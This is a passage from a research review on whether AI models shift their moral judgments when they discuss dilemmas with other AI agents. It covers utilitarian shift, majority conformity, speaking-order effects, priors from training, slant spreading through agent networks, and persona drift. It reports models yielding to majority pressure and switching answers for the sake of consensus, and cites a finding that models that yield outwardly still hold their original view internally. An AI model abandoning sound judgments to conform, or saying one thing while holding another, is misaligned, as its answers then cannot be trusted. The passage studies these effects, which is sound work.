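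Disagreement over standards of evidence makes splitting the difference less attractive, even where there is a truth to find. *Peer disagreement under multiple epistemic systems* (2013), by Rogier De Langhe, extends the Hegselmann-Krause model to agents that may process evidence by different standards. It finds that consensus is worth less among such agents and that splitting the difference is no longer the best strategy. A and B may be in this position if one thinks intuitions about cases should overrule principles and the other thinks the reverse.

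How much disagreement matters also depends on whether the same arguments can reasonably support more than one moral view. Kelly argues that the equal weight view depends on the Uniqueness Thesis, the thesis that a body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence in a claim rational. Suppose instead that any confidence from 0.2 to 0.4 is a reasonable response to the arguments about the lie. If A is at 0.2 and a peer is at 0.4, their disagreement is no sign that either has made a mistake, and neither has to move. B's 0.8 would still be a reason for doubt, because it lies outside that range. Kelly rejects the thesis but grants it for the sake of argument when he criticizes the equal weight view.

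Experiments could help with the question of reliability, though they can't show whether the Uniqueness Thesis is true of morality. Researchers could give agents moral arguments that contain planted errors, such as a false factual claim or a principle that contradicts a judgment the agent has just made. They could record each agent's verdict separately, then count how many errors remain in groups that conciliate and in groups that stay steadfast. The test would also show how often copies miss the same errors. It wouldn't cover mistakes about which values matter, because researchers can't plant one without first deciding who is right.

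## Whether group discussion changes AI moral judgments

Language models that discuss a moral dilemma with one another usually end up agreeing. It is less clear whether discussion moves them toward particular verdicts, and whether the arguments cause any shift. Most of the direct evidence comes from three experiments on models released in 2024 and 2025.

### Copies of one model in discussion

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, aiming for consensus, and then each rated the act privately. The researchers treated a higher rating as more utilitarian,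 that is, as putting the best overall outcome ahead of a rule against harming people.

Groups gave higher ratings on "personal" dilemmas, in which someone directly harms another person, such as by pushing one person to save five. Ratings didn't change significantly on "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many.

For personal dilemmas, being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. If a third of solo ratings for an act were above 4, nearly half of group ratings would be. The factor for individual models ranged from 1.8 for GPT-4.1 to 5.2 for Gemma 3, though for GPT-4.1 only groups of three showed a significant effect. Average solo ratings ranged from 2.7 to 3.6, on the disapproving side of the scale.

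In one published conversation, two copies discussed a wartime dilemma. An enemy doctor plans to perform fatal experiments on a child, and a parent must choose which of two children to hand over or lose both. The first copy rated choosing one at 2, and the second, after reading that answer, rated it 3. Every later change was upward. Both copies finished the discussion at 6, and one of them privately rated it 7.

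The early messages give relevant reasons, such as that the parent is acting under coercion. The later messages give weaker ones. The second copy went from 5 to 6 after suggesting that the ordeal might lead to personal growth and that the current scores might not fully reflect how complex the situation was. But complexity doesn't favor a higher score over a lower one.

The experiment can't show that group discussion caused the rise. Solo models answered once, while models in groups answered in every round and then again in private. A solo model that reconsidered its answer as many times might also have moved from 2 to 6, as it would if it were already disposed to settle on 6.

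### Why the ratings rose

Groups of people also become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a recent study that attributes this shift entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. The people in those groups cared as much about moral rules as individuals did, and were no more inclined to act. Keshmirian's team gave language models further questionnaires to see whether the same was true of them.

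One questionnaire measures equal concern for everyone's welfare separately from willingness to cause harm for a good end. Willingness to cause harm rose significantly in groups of every model except Qwen3. The paper also reports an overall rise in equal concern, but five of its six estimates for individual models are negative, three of them significantly. If those estimates are right, the groups became more willing to cause harm without becoming more impartial.

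Another questionnaire varies whether acting or doing nothing has the best outcome, and whether that choice follows or breaks a moral rule. Across all the models, approval rose significantly only where acting had the best outcome and broke no rule. Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people. But an agent that approves more strongly of warning the neighbors about a gas leak may care more about the consequences or about the duty to warn, or it may just prefer acting to doing nothing.

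Cases where consequences and rules conflict are more informative, and the models differed on them. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents became more willing to break a rule when doing so led to the best outcome. Groups of Llama 3.3 agents did too, but they also became more favorable to some choices that led to the worst outcome. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the shift has different causes in models than in people, and that the causes vary between models, though these causes are less clear than the differences between models.

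Emotion may be part of the reason discussion changes AI judgments. One explanation for the shift in humans is that being in a group reduces stress and negative feelings. An automatic classifier labeled 39% of the solo arguments as expressing disgust, compared with 19% of the group arguments. However, agents spend much of their discussion thanking and praising each other, which could change the labels without changing how they view the act.

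Groups don't become more accepting of every kind of harm. Another set of dilemmas involves harm through inaction, such as not telling a close friend about a partner's betrayal in order to preserve the relationship. Staying silent in this way is much more like the kind lie than pushing someone to their death is. On these dilemmas, groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 agents became less accepting than solo agents, while groups of Qwen2.5 agents became more accepting. We therefore can't predict from the utilitarian shift which way A and B would move.

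### Debating everyday disputes

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had different models debate each other about 1,000 disputes from the Reddit community "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The researchers chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. A model could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or say that it needed more information.

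In the main format, two models answered simultaneously. If they disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. The prompt told the models that reaching the correct verdict was the top priority and warned them against switching just to reach consensus.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
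| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

These percentages cover all 1,000 disputes, including those where the models agreed immediately. When Claude and GPT disagreed, Claude changed its verdict 83% of the time and GPT 9%. When Gemini and GPT disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict 89% of the time and GPT 1%.

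The models therefore reached agreement mostly by moving to GPT's verdict. GPT was also the most lenient toward posters, clearing them and blaming the other party in about 80% of its first verdicts, compared with a little over half for Claude and Gemini. In this format, an analyst could predict GPT's final verdicts well without modeling its partner, but would need to know which model Claude was debating to predict Claude's.

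### Speaking order

GPT no longer resisted agreement when the models took turns. If Claude spoke first, the two agreed in the first round in nearly 90% of disputes, compared with 66% when neither had seen the other's answer. If GPT spoke first, they agreed in the first round only about 40% of the time. Reading GPT's verdict first seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree. When Gemini spoke second, it agreed with either partner about 90% of the time.

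Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted one equation to all their debates to separate a model's habit of repeating itself from its habit of following others. For a verdict v,

log-odds of v = θ + φ + α × (1 if the model chose v last round) + γ × (number of earlier speakers this round who chose v) + γ′ × (number of times v came up in earlier rounds).

Here θ is the model's general leaning toward v, and φ is the effect of the particular dispute. The estimates are easier to read as multipliers on the odds.

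| Model | For repeating its last verdict | For each earlier speaker this round | For each mention in earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.5 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Suppose GPT has not yet answered and has a 20% chance of blaming neither party. If one earlier speaker blames neither, that chance rises to about 68%. Once GPT has given its own verdict, that verdict influences its later answers about as strongly. This may be because GPT sticks to whichever verdict it encounters first, its own or someone else's.

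If agent A runs on GPT-4.1, whether it condemns the kind lie could depend on whether it answers before or after reading what agent B wrote, even though both agents might have the same arguments available either way.

When all three models debated, they agreed on almost every dispute, but the speaking order still affected the verdict. When GPT went first and Claude last, the models cleared the poster of blame in more than 70% of disputes. This effect disappeared when GPT went first and Claude second.

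### Values that seemed to win others over

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT more often appealed to personal autonomy, boundaries and honest communication, while Claude more often appealed to constructive dialogue and reconciliation. A value counted as "inherited" if a model cited it after changing its verdict, and its opponent had cited it in the first round but the model had not. Claude and Gemini often inherited values of personal liberty from GPT. GPT rarely changed its verdict, but when it did, it most often inherited empathy and understanding.

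The models' stated values also converged. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% in debates that ended without consensus.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat inherited values as a rough sign of which values were most convincing. But a model that has switched verdicts has to justify the new one, and the obvious way is to cite values that support it. If A copied B's approval of the kind lie without thinking, A's next explanation would probably still mention the friend's feelings.

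The researchers ran each debate only once and never had a model reconsider alone, so some of the changes may be chance variation in a model's answers.

### Driving dilemmas

*The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, an unpublished manuscript by Todorov, Müller and colleagues, uses dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car must hit one of two groups, which may differ in age, gender, fitness, social status, species or number. The models that debated these dilemmas were Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek Chat.

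The five models first voted privately on each of 1,000 dilemmas. If they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and reasons, then debated in random order for up to five rounds. They were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas before debate and on 94.7% by the end.

Todorov and colleagues compared these decisions with the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world. They measured each preference as the difference between how often the two sides are spared. If a model spares the humans in 80% of conflicts between humans and animals, and the animals in 20%, its preference for humans is 0.6. Across nine such preferences, the average gap between the models and people rose from 0.209 for the initial votes to 0.315 for the final decisions.

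| Preference concerning | Distance before debate | Distance after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 0.030 | 0.368 |
| More or fewer lives | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| Higher or lower social status | 0.010 | 0.169 |
| Younger or older people | 0.341 | 0.280 |
| Women or men | 0.112 | 0.005 |

According to the manuscript, debate makes verdicts more extreme by replacing graded preferences with simple rules such as "always save humans". Pressure from the majority seems to drive this, since starting in the minority multiplied a model's odds of changing its vote by about 27. Qwen began closest to human preferences, at a distance of 0.111, but changed its vote in 34% of dilemmas and finished at 0.320.

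### How much of the change debate explains

Part of the rise in distance comes from averaging the models' votes before the debate. Suppose people's preference on some question is 0.5, agent A's is 0.2 and agent B's is 0.8. Each agent is 0.3 away from people, but their average matches people exactly. If B persuades A, the average rises to 0.8 and its distance from people rises from 0 to 0.3, even though neither agent has moved further from people. In the driving experiment, the models' individual distances averaged 0.277 before debate and 0.313 afterward, a rise about a third as large as the headline figure.

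Majority voting alone can also make a group more extreme than its members. If five agents each spare the humans 80% of the time and vote independently, the majority spares them 94% of the time. Before the debate, the five models' preferences for humans over animals averaged 0.61. By the same arithmetic, an immediate majority vote would have given a preference of about 0.93. After the debate it was about 0.95, so the debate may have added very little.

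The results on social status are better evidence that debate mattered. The models initially preferred to spare people of higher status, by 0.33 on average. A majority vote should have strengthened this preference to nearly 0.6, but after debate it had fallen to 0.17. Todorov and colleagues don't report what a majority vote without debate would have decided, though they could calculate it from their data.

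The largest distances concern lawbreaking, and they may reflect an error. The published figures imply that the models prefer to spare people who cross on a red light, yet in one of the printed debates, all five models end up sparing the pedestrians who obeyed the signal. If the sign of this preference is wrong, the overall distances should be about 0.13 and 0.24, and the rise would be the same.

### Whether distance from people is moral error

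A group can move away from average human preferences without making a moral mistake. In the driving experiment, the models came to care less about social status, which counted as worse because people in the Moral Machine cared about it more. The models also acquired a preference between women and men, which counted as better because people have such a preference. Many moral philosophers would call the first change better and the second worse. Todorov and colleagues decline to say that the final decisions were morally worse.

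The measure also penalizes firm views. Suppose 80% of people would always save the human and 20% would always save the animal. The average preference is 0.6, though nobody's own view is graded. A group of AIs that always saves the human would be 0.4 from this average, even though it agrees with most people every time. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models already show almost deterministic preferences when answering alone on Moral Machine dilemmas where human responses are more graded.

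People in the Moral Machine also answered without discussion. Groups of people might become more extreme too, and the comparison can't tell us.

The gap between AIs' moral judgments and people's still matters to a developer who wants AIs to act as the public would wish. If widely shared human judgments tend to be right, the gap is also some evidence that the AIs are wrong. Whether the utilitarian shift is an error depends on whether utilitarians are right about pushing one person to save five.

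### Agreement is easier to predict than direction

Claude and GPT ended up agreeing on about 91% of the Reddit disputes, and GPT and Gemini on 83%. The five models given driving dilemmas ended up agreeing on 95% of them. Copies of one model presumably agree at least as easily, though Keshmirian and colleagues mainly report how far ratings moved. These results suggest that discussion brings agreement, at least when the prompt presents agreement as desirable, as it did in every experiment.

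The direction of the change is much less consistent. In the Reddit disputes, it depended on which models took part and which spoke first. The other two experiments both appear to show a utilitarian shift. In the driving experiment, the models' preference for saving more lives rose from 0.71 to 0.90 on average. But counting the models' votes would also have strengthened that preference, so the driving result only weakly confirms the shift.

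A compromise can also be a verdict that none of the models started with. In one Reddit dispute, a man refused to spend his savings on a Disneyland trip that his girlfriend had declared a dealbreaker. Gemini initially blamed the girlfriend, while Claude and GPT blamed neither person. After two rounds in which the other models maintained that neither was at fault, Gemini changed its verdict to blame both.

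All these results are verdicts after a handful of rounds, which may not be the models' endpoints.

### Reasons or conformity

None of the three designs can separate persuasion by reasons from conformity, because an agent always receives another agent's verdict and reasons together. Some results do point to conformity. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated the simultaneous debates with a prompt that made consensus as important as correctness, GPT changed its verdict about five times as often when debating Claude and 18 times as often when debating Gemini. The new prompt contained no moral argument, so the extra changes came from a greater willingness to agree.

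Models also appealed openly to the majority in the driving debates. In one, four models favored sparing three elderly people who were crossing legally, while Qwen favored sparing three children who were crossing on red. Grok cited the "strong consensus" of four out of five for its side, and Qwen eventually gave in. Deferring to a majority isn't necessarily irrational, since peers' opinions can be evidence, though they are weaker evidence if the peers are also following the majority.

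Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separate these influences for factual questions. Five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions. When they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, starting from its first answer each time: reconsidering alone, seeing only the others' answers, and seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

Agents changed 37% of 5,200 answers just by reconsidering them. Of the remaining answers, they switched 29% to another agent's answer after seeing only the other agents' answers, and another 15% only after also seeing the reasoning. Of the switches made only after seeing the reasoning, 30% went from wrong to right and 34% from right to wrong.

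If moral verdicts are as unstable as factual answers, some of Claude's changes in the Reddit debates had nothing to do with GPT. The share of such changes could be quite different for moral verdicts, though, since even on factual questions it ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

Hao and colleagues also tested whether a message persuades merely by looking like an argument. They chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from one other agent. GPT-4o adopted the answer 65% of the time when the message only asserted it and 78% when the message also included text that resembled reasoning but didn't address the question. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding such text lowered adoption from 24% to 12%. A plausible but wrong argument about the question persuaded every model more often than the irrelevant text did.

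An AI that changes its answer during a group discussion may not have changed its view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal states and found that agents that yield to a unanimous majority still represent the premise behind their original answer. Similarly, an AI might tell another that a lie was fine while still representing it as wrong, but this needs to be tested for moral questions.

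### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could adapt the factual test to the kind lie. They would start with A's first answer, that the lie was wrong, and give copies of A different things to read before each copy answers again.

| What A reads | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only its own first answer | A's verdict is unstable |
| B's verdict | A gives weight to B's opinion |
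| B's verdict and a long passage with no reasons in it | A responds to the look of an argument |
| B's argument, without B's verdict or name | A responds to the reason |

The first row is the baseline for the others. Every copy should answer the same number of times, so that the effect of extra thinking isn't mistaken for social influence. An argument can reveal its author's verdict, so the researchers should also vary its content. One version could mention that the friend has already decided to abandon the project, which is relevant to whether the lie did harm, and another could mention the color of the friend's coat, which is not. If both facts change A's judgment by the same amount, A isn't responding to reasons.

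Afterward, the researchers could check whether A's values had changed by asking A about the hidden diagnosis in a new session without B's messages. For groups, they would also need to compare discussion with plain voting. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) does this, using independent votes that take the same amount of computing power as the discussion.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in the three experiments are now outdated, and nobody seems to have repeated any of the experiments on models from 2026. The closest test is in *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), which used 78 moral dilemmas and eight models, including GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It measured the probability that a model assigned to each answer on a seven-point scale, which can reveal changes too small to alter the model's verdict.

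In one study, each of seven models answered, read arguments from three copies of itself with assigned positions, and answered again. The two less capable models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, steadily lost confidence as more copies disagreed with them. The five more capable models became more confident in their first answer even when two of the three copies disagreed. When all three copies disagreed, the more capable models abandoned their first answer in 42% of cases and the less capable ones in 92%.

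However, newer models aren't always more independent. When all three copies opposed its first answer, GPT-5.4's probability for that answer fell by 0.38, about as much as Phi-4's, while the older DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by 0.22. Three models were most confident with one ally and two opponents, even more than with three allies, so their confidence didn't simply rise with the number of allies or supporting arguments.

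The AI models also moved a smaller share of the way toward positions farther from their own, much as in Hegselmann and Krause's model. When an argument favored a position one or two points away, a model typically closed 30–50% of the gap. At four points or more, it closed 7–24%. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness explained little of this. The effect didn't appear on a small set of factual questions.

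Models are also more likely to adopt a position when it is presented as their own past answer. Wang and Koch gave models a position they hadn't favored and attributed it either to the model itself or to another AI. GPT-4o adopted the position 91% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own previous answer, but only 17% when it presented it as another AI's. For GPT-5.4, the gap was just 5 percentage points. GPT-4.1's resistance to changing its verdict in simultaneous debates may therefore have been partly due to the first verdict being its own, and a newer GPT model might behave differently.

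Wang and Koch chose which positions the copies would defend, so their results can't show where newer models would go in a free discussion. It isn't known whether a group of newer models would still become more willing to push one person to save five.

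## Whether AIs influence one another or follow their training

Suppose ten copies of a model discuss the kind lie and all end up at 70 on the 0 to 100 scale. They may have persuaded one another, or their shared training may have led each to 70 anyway. In the experiment on electric-vehicle subsidies, Claude Opus 5 agents came to agree about as closely without discussion as with it.

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, proposes a test that starts several groups at different average opinions and checks whether their final averages differ. If agents average the views they begin with, a group that starts with a higher average should end with a higher one. If they return to a view learned in training, every group should end at about the same average.

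### How the test works

Yang extends the Friedkin-Johnsen model by adding the AI model's prior p, which is the answer the AI model gives when it is alone. An agent gives weight γ to the opinions it reads, weight η to the prior, and the remaining weight to its own first opinion.

xᵢ(t+1) = γ × [average opinion that agent i reads] + η × p + (1 − γ − η) × xᵢ(0)

Let m₀ be the group's starting average and m its final one. If all agents have equal influence, m no longer changes once

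m = γm + ηp + (1 − γ − η)m₀.

Solving for m gives

m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, where κ = η/(1 − γ).

κ is the weight of the prior in the final average. If two groups start with averages of 20 and 80, the prior is 50 and κ is 0.5, they end at 35 and 65. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 30, so the slope of final average against starting average is 0.5, which is 1 − κ. The slope ranges from 0, when the starting opinions have no effect, to 1, when the prior has none.

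The average change doesn't show the prior's effect. One group rose by 15 points and the other fell by 15, so the average change is zero even though the prior accounted for half of the movement.

Agents that listen more to one another can end up closer to their training. With η = 0.2 and γ = 0.6, κ is 0.5. If γ is 0.2 instead, κ falls to 0.25 and the same groups end at 27.5 and 72.5. Listening more can have this effect because weight on other agents replaces weight on an agent's own first opinion, and those agents' opinions have already been pulled toward the prior.

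### Debatable claims and settled facts

Yang ran the test on groups of agents that exchanged opinions as numbers, and chose their starting opinions. The table gives the average change, in points, across groups with different starting averages.

| Claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
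| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On nuclear power and three other debatable topics (remote work, social media and genetically modified food), no model's average changed by more than 1.5 points, and the slopes were close to 1. On the two settled facts, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups moved most or all of the way back to the answer the model gives on its own, and DeepSeek groups moved part of the way. For example, Claude rated the flat-Earth claim at about 2 when answering alone, and its groups started at an average of 48, so a full return would be a drop of about 46 points. Gemini groups averaged their starting opinions even on the shape of the Earth.

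A prior near 0 lies at the end of the scale, which might distort the results. Yang therefore also used three facts with answers in the middle, such as the share of the Earth's surface that water covers (71%), and started groups at 15 and at 90. Qwen3.7-Max groups reached the right answer from both starting points on all three facts, and Claude and GPT-5.5 groups did so on two. Gemini groups mostly stayed near their starting averages. In 2023, Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues attributed consensus among language models to a built-in bias toward accuracy. Yang's results suggest that the bias depends on the model and the question.

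None of these claims is about morality. The kind lie is presumably more like nuclear power than the flat Earth, because thoughtful people disagree about it, while "slavery was wrong" may behave like a settled fact. If so, discussion would matter for some moral views and hardly at all for others. Returning to the prior isn't always bad. If a group starts out defending slavery, we would want it to return to the view it learned in training.

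Gemini's results may also have little to do with influence. If an agent starts at 80 on the flat Earth question, it is because a researcher assigned it that position, and Gemini may be better at keeping to an assigned role.

### What a slope of 1 leaves open

Agents that ignored one another and kept their first opinions would also produce a slope of 1, so the test must also measure whether opinions within each group came closer together. They did in Yang's numerical exchanges. When every agent read every other, the final spread was 0.2 points for Claude and 3.6 for DeepSeek.

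A bigger problem is that Yang's groups talked for only a few rounds, so a slope near 1 on nuclear power doesn't rule out a slow return to the prior. The formula assumes that first opinions keep influencing later ones, but Yang found that the models that moved most in written discussion, Claude and GPT-5.5, held on to their latest opinion and gave their first one a weight of at most 0.08. Without the influence of first opinions, any leaning from training eventually determines where the group ends up, however weak it is. If that leaning closes 2% of the remaining distance to the prior each round, a group that starts at 80 with a prior of 50 is still at 77 after five rounds, but at 54 after 100.

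### One neighbor and a group

To measure susceptibility, Yang showed an agent a neighbor's opinion, varied that opinion across the scale, and recorded how far the agent's own opinion moved for each point of difference. Susceptibility ranged from 0.15 for Claude to 0.43 for DeepSeek and hardly changed with the wording of the prompt. But a number attributed to nobody had almost the same effect as a neighbor's opinion (0.50 against 0.47 for DeepSeek), so at least in this task, the agents were responding more to the number than to the peer it came from.

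These values didn't predict what happened when six agents held a written discussion.

| Model | Response to one neighbor's number | Response to a group's written arguments | Final spread of opinions in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | at most 0.01 | 59–76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | at most 0.01 | 59–76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | at most 0.01 | 59–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
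| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The two models that responded least to one neighbor were the only ones whose groups came to agree. Part of this reversal is explained by the models responding differently to written arguments than to numbers. One neighbor's written argument moved GPT-5.5 more than a number did (0.35), and it moved DeepSeek less than a number did (0.27). But DeepSeek's response also fell from 0.27 with one neighbor's argument to almost nothing with a group's arguments, which the change from numbers to writing doesn't explain.

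That is hard to reconcile with averaging, because in DeGroot's model an agent that gives weight to one neighbor can't give none to several neighbors who hold the same view. Yang thinks the results also count against Hegselmann and Krause's model, but this is less clear, since an agent with limited tolerance might follow a neighbor close to its own view and ignore a group far from it. Across 15 models, those that responded more to one neighbor tended to respond less to a group, though this could be chance (p = 0.07). The response to a group better predicted how far apart opinions ended up, with a correlation of −0.70 across 16 models.

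A researcher who tests A only with B could therefore be wrong about how A behaves among ten agents. The network also matters. When each agent could read only two others, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups still had a spread of about 35 points at the end.

No model polarized without prompting. Agents with strong opinions either moved toward a hostile neighbor or stayed where they were. Yang also set up two communities at opposite ends of the scale. By default, the gap between them shrank to 38–55% of its original size. When prompts told the agents to favor evidence for their own side, the gap ended at 102–109% of its original size. Yang calls this induced polarization, but a 60-point gap would have grown by only 1 to 5 points, so the prompts mostly preserved the existing division.

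### Changing what an agent reads

A researcher can rule out shared training as an explanation more directly by giving copies of one agent different things to read. The copies have the same training, so any systematic difference in their answers comes from what they read.

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) did this for 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a questionnaire psychologists use to compare what people care about. They asked agents ten yes-or-no questions about each value. Before answering, an agent read the answers of five other agents, some of them prompted to endorse or reject the value as strongly as possible. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 10. An agent's susceptibility is how much its score changes when the average score of the answers it reads changes by one point.

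Averaged over all 56 values, susceptibility was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures can't be compared with Yang's, because the models are much older and read five answers instead of one. They still show that other agents' answers can change the values a model expresses, by about a third to three-fifths of the difference in the answers it reads.

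Susceptibility varied even more between values than between models. For Qwen3-8B, three values that Liu and colleagues picked as examples had susceptibilities of 0.28, 0.59 and 0.98. Preserving one's public image, being influential and detachment from worldly concerns were easy to shift, while true friendship, self-discipline and social power were hard to shift. Liu and colleagues suggest that widely shared norms are harder to shift. Social power doesn't fit that explanation well, though a model might reject it as firmly as it endorses the other two.

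Such differences could change how an agent weighs one value against another, even if nobody argues about their relative importance. Suppose A's susceptibility is 0.3 for honesty and 0.6 for kindness, and the ratings in the messages it reads fall by 2 points for both values. A's score for honesty then falls by 0.6 and its score for kindness by 1.2. A now cares more about honesty relative to kindness and may judge the kind lie more harshly.

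The five agents also influenced the reader more when they had different contexts, and so gave more varied answers, than when their contexts were identical, although the average score was about the same. Copies that phrase a shared opinion in different ways might therefore be more persuasive than they should be.

### How a disturbance travels

Liu and colleagues then arranged agents in layers of five, with each layer reading the previous layer's output, and slanted only what the first layer read. The effect lasted through many layers for values with high susceptibility but faded quickly for those with low susceptibility. If each layer passed on a share of the effect equal to the value's susceptibility, 94% would remain after three layers at a susceptibility of 0.98, 21% at 0.59 and 2% at 0.28.

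The same arithmetic explains how influence and training can both affect a model's views. Suppose a model left to itself scores honesty at 6, and slanted messages push the first layer down to 0. At a susceptibility of 0.59, the next layers score 2.5, 3.9 and 4.8, and later ones approach 6 again. The scores return to the view from training even though each layer strongly influences the next. Evidence that agents influence one another in a single exchange therefore doesn't show that the influence changes where they end up.

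The shape of the network determines how far a disturbance spreads. In chains, stars, trees and other arrangements, slanting what one agent read had more effect if that agent held a central position and could reach more of the others, directly or through other agents. It had less effect if the agent also read many ordinary messages, since one slanted message is half of what an agent reads when there is one other message and a tenth when there are nine others. A coordinator that reads everyone is therefore harder to disturb than an agent with a single source, but has more effect on the others once disturbed.

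Liu and colleagues also tried a writing team in which a planner passed an outline to a drafter, which passed its text to a reviser. They gave a slanted instruction only to the planner. For both values they tested, detachment and national security, the slant remained nearly as strong, losing at most 0.11 points on a rating scale. This is a warning for anyone who uses such teams, but it is weaker evidence about the reviser's own values, since a reviser may leave a slant in place because its job is to improve the prose.

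In all these tests, each agent answers once and can influence only the agents that answer after it. The agent with the slanted view never hears back from them, so the tests measure its effect on the others without the feedback that could change its own view.

### Personas that never took hold

Experiments like Yang's rely on agents accepting the views researchers give them. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, a September 2026 study using the World Values Survey, found that agents often don't. It gave about 1,200 agents personas based on real survey respondents. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival (a concern with security) to self-expression. Each agent had about six conversations with partners from other cultures, on topics such as the retirement age and AI in hiring, and kept notes on earlier conversations. A language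 model judged which values the agents expressed.

| Model | Failed to express assigned values at the outset | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67.9% | 6.4% |

These figures count a "balanced" position as a failure when the persona should lean one way. Under more lenient scoring, GPT-4o failed in 47.5% of cases, and drift was between 0.8% and 2.4%.

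Some of the early failures could be the result of a partner's influence rather than of training overriding the persona. "The outset" means an agent's first two conversations, and by then a partner had already been arguing with it. Personas with a persuasive style had three to five times the odds of failing, which suggests that arguing matters, though it is unclear whether the partner does. The measure of drift can also understate change, because it compares those first two conversations with the whole history, which includes them. An agent that changed its values in its third conversation would still have a third of its record from before the change. Asking each agent about its values before its first conversation would have separated the effects of training and influence.

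Part of the problem was the biographical detail in the personas. In a smaller test with 82 personas, the researchers removed details such as age, religion and country and kept only the assigned values. GPT-4o then expressed the assigned values in 71% of cases instead of 44%, and Gemini in 68% instead of 45%. Gemma improved only from 32% to 39%. The models may have been inferring values from the biography and giving that inference more weight than the stated values.

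The population's mix of values also changed. Agents the judge placed on the traditional and survival sides made up 10% of the assigned personas, but 18% of the final ones for GPT-4o and nearly 40% for the other two models. Moderates on both scales fell from 20% to 13% or less. The researchers describe this as a distortion that repeated interaction can cause. But they compared the agents' final values with the assigned ones, not with those the agents expressed at the start, so the comparison doesn't show that interaction caused the change. Since the measured drift was so small, most of the distortion was probably there from the first conversations.

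### Two studies of Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modeled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote there while people watch, which lets researchers observe agents outside experiments. Two studies of its first weeks seem to contradict each other.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, call their finding "interaction without influence". Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents and found that they moved away from the personas stated in their profiles as they interacted. Both studies turned each text into a list of numbers representing its content, then measured the similarity between texts, with 1 as the maximum.

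| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Similarity to a post, before and after an agent commented on it | No more change than for a random post from the same day |
| Li and colleagues | An agent's next ten posts with its own popular and unpopular ones | No more movement toward the popular ones than with shuffled votes |
| Feng and colleagues | An agent's posts and comments with its profile, over seven days | Average similarity fell from 0.509 to 0.476 |
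| Feng and colleagues | An agent's posts with its profile, before and after its most upvoted post | Less similar afterward for 71% of 9,214 agents |

Both findings can be true because the two teams measure different things. Feng and colleagues measure how far an agent moves from the fixed text of its profile, but not what it moves toward. Li and colleagues measure whether agents move toward particular posts or toward the average of the forum, and they found no general movement toward either. Suppose A's profile describes it as a student of ethics who values honesty. A comments on B's defense of kind lies, then spends the next week posting about cryptocurrency. Feng's team would record a move away from A's profile, while Li's team would record no move toward B.

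The drift from personas may not have much to do with other agents' opinions. As in the survey study, most of the gap between agents' profiles and what they wrote was there before any drift. The average similarity on the first day was 0.509, only slightly above the typical 0.491 that Feng and colleagues found when they paired texts with the profiles of randomly chosen agents.

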